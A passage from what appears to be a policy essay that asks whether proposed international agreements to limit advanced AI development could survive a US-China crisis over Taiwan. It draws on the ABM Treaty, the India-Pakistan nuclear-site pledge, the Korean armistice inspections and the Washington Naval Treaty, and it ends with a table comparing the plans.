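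This defence is partly right, but an AI agreement would do little about the dispute over Taiwan's sovereignty. If the chance of a Taiwan crisis were 10% and the AI race accounted for a fifth of it, an agreement that ended the race would lower the chance only to 8%. The comparison with 1941 also depends on leaders seeing AI as a threat as obvious as an invading army. MIRI acknowledges that neither government is worried enough about superintelligence to sign its draft today.

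The main objection is that these plans need cooperation most when it is least available. Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as the balance of power changes. This problem would be especially acute for a country losing a war, which might see an AI breakthrough as its last chance. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) likewise treat sufficient stability among competing powers as a prerequisite for living safely with advanced AI.

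The chip supply adds a conflict of interest. Astral Codex Ten says joint control of new chips would be easy because all the important companies and factories are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". If China blockaded Taiwan, it would be trying to coerce the place where most of the factories are while sharing control of the chips with the United States. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* warns that Taiwan's chip production could become a bargaining chip even before a full-scale war. The United States might then have to choose between a peace deal that gave China more chips and an AI agreement that limited them.

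### Agreements that lasted through hostile periods

The objection seems to apply more to making agreements than to keeping them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972. They could hardly have negotiated it in 1980, just after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but they did not abandon it, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Each side checked the other's compliance mainly by satellite. The treaty also survived some cheating. In 1983 American intelligence found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one, and Moscow did not admit the violation until 1989.

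India and Pakistan have an even simpler arrangement, a 1988 promise not to attack each other's nuclear sites. They have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992, including in 2002, when both armies were mobilised along the border. Neither is known to have attacked a listed site, even in the fighting of 1999 and 2025. This record is the best evidence that Mazarr's pledge could work, although destroying a nuclear site could spread radiation across the border to the attacker, a danger that attacking a data centre would not carry.

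Inspections have fared worse, as New START showed. Neutral inspectors do not always solve the problem. The 1953 Korean War armistice assigned inspectors from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia to check that neither side brought in extra weapons. The American-led command accused the communist side of evading the inspectors and ended inspections in the South in 1956. A year later it announced it would no longer observe the limit on new weapons.

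A better example is the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian troops occupied in March 2022. Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency arrived that September and stayed through years of fighting. Both governments had reason to fear an accident, and neither had to let the other's officials in. But the experts' job was to monitor nuclear safety, not to stop either side from using a weapon.

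For the most part, the agreements that lasted required things a rival could check from a distance or receive in writing. But MIRI's draft and Plan A both depend on knowing what happens inside buildings.

### What a wartime clause could say

MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for declaring and scrapping weapons, but does not adopt its clause on war. That clause let a country at war suspend most of the treaty's limits during the fighting, after notifying the other parties. The country still could not turn ships it had promised to scrap back into warships, and all the parties were to meet after the war to consider changes to the treaty. Nobody tested the clause, because Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936, before it went to war with the other members.

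An AI agreement could do something similar but protect its central promise, so that inspections by the enemy might stop during a war while the ban on large training runs continued. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention promise "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons so that the ban also applies in wartime, though Syria used them after joining. Inspectors from countries that both sides trusted could remain in the largest data centres, provided they already lived nearby and knew the equipment. The clause could also set a date for ordinary inspections to resume.

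The hardest part would be protecting declared data centres from attack. An attacker could use a register of chips as a list of targets, and a government that expected air strikes would want to scatter its chips. Mazarr recommends scattering them, whereas MIRI wants them in a few places that inspectors can reach. Both governments could promise not to attack the declared sites, as India and Pakistan do, but armed forces would then have a reason to move their own computing there. The neutral inspectors would have to check for military use as well as training, and the two armed forces would have to let them.

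| Plan | Score | What the two sides must agree | How they check | After a three-month blockade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazarr | 1 | Not to attack each other's AI projects | Their own intelligence agencies | Dispersed data centres, and a pledge that neither side fully trusts |
| Barnett and Scher | At least 1 | An Off Switch, then a halt | Monitoring of chips and data centres | An Off Switch, if both countries had built one and would still use it |
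| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 1 | A ban on large training runs and some research | Chip registers, resident inspectors, satellites | A ban that satellites alone cannot verify |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | At least 1 | Joint control of chips and a shared ceiling on AI | Audited data centres | Older chips at home; newer ones at risk of seizure or destruction |
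| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | At least 1 | Which AI projects would provoke sabotage | Intelligence on rivals' projects | Threats that are hard to separate from the rest of the war |
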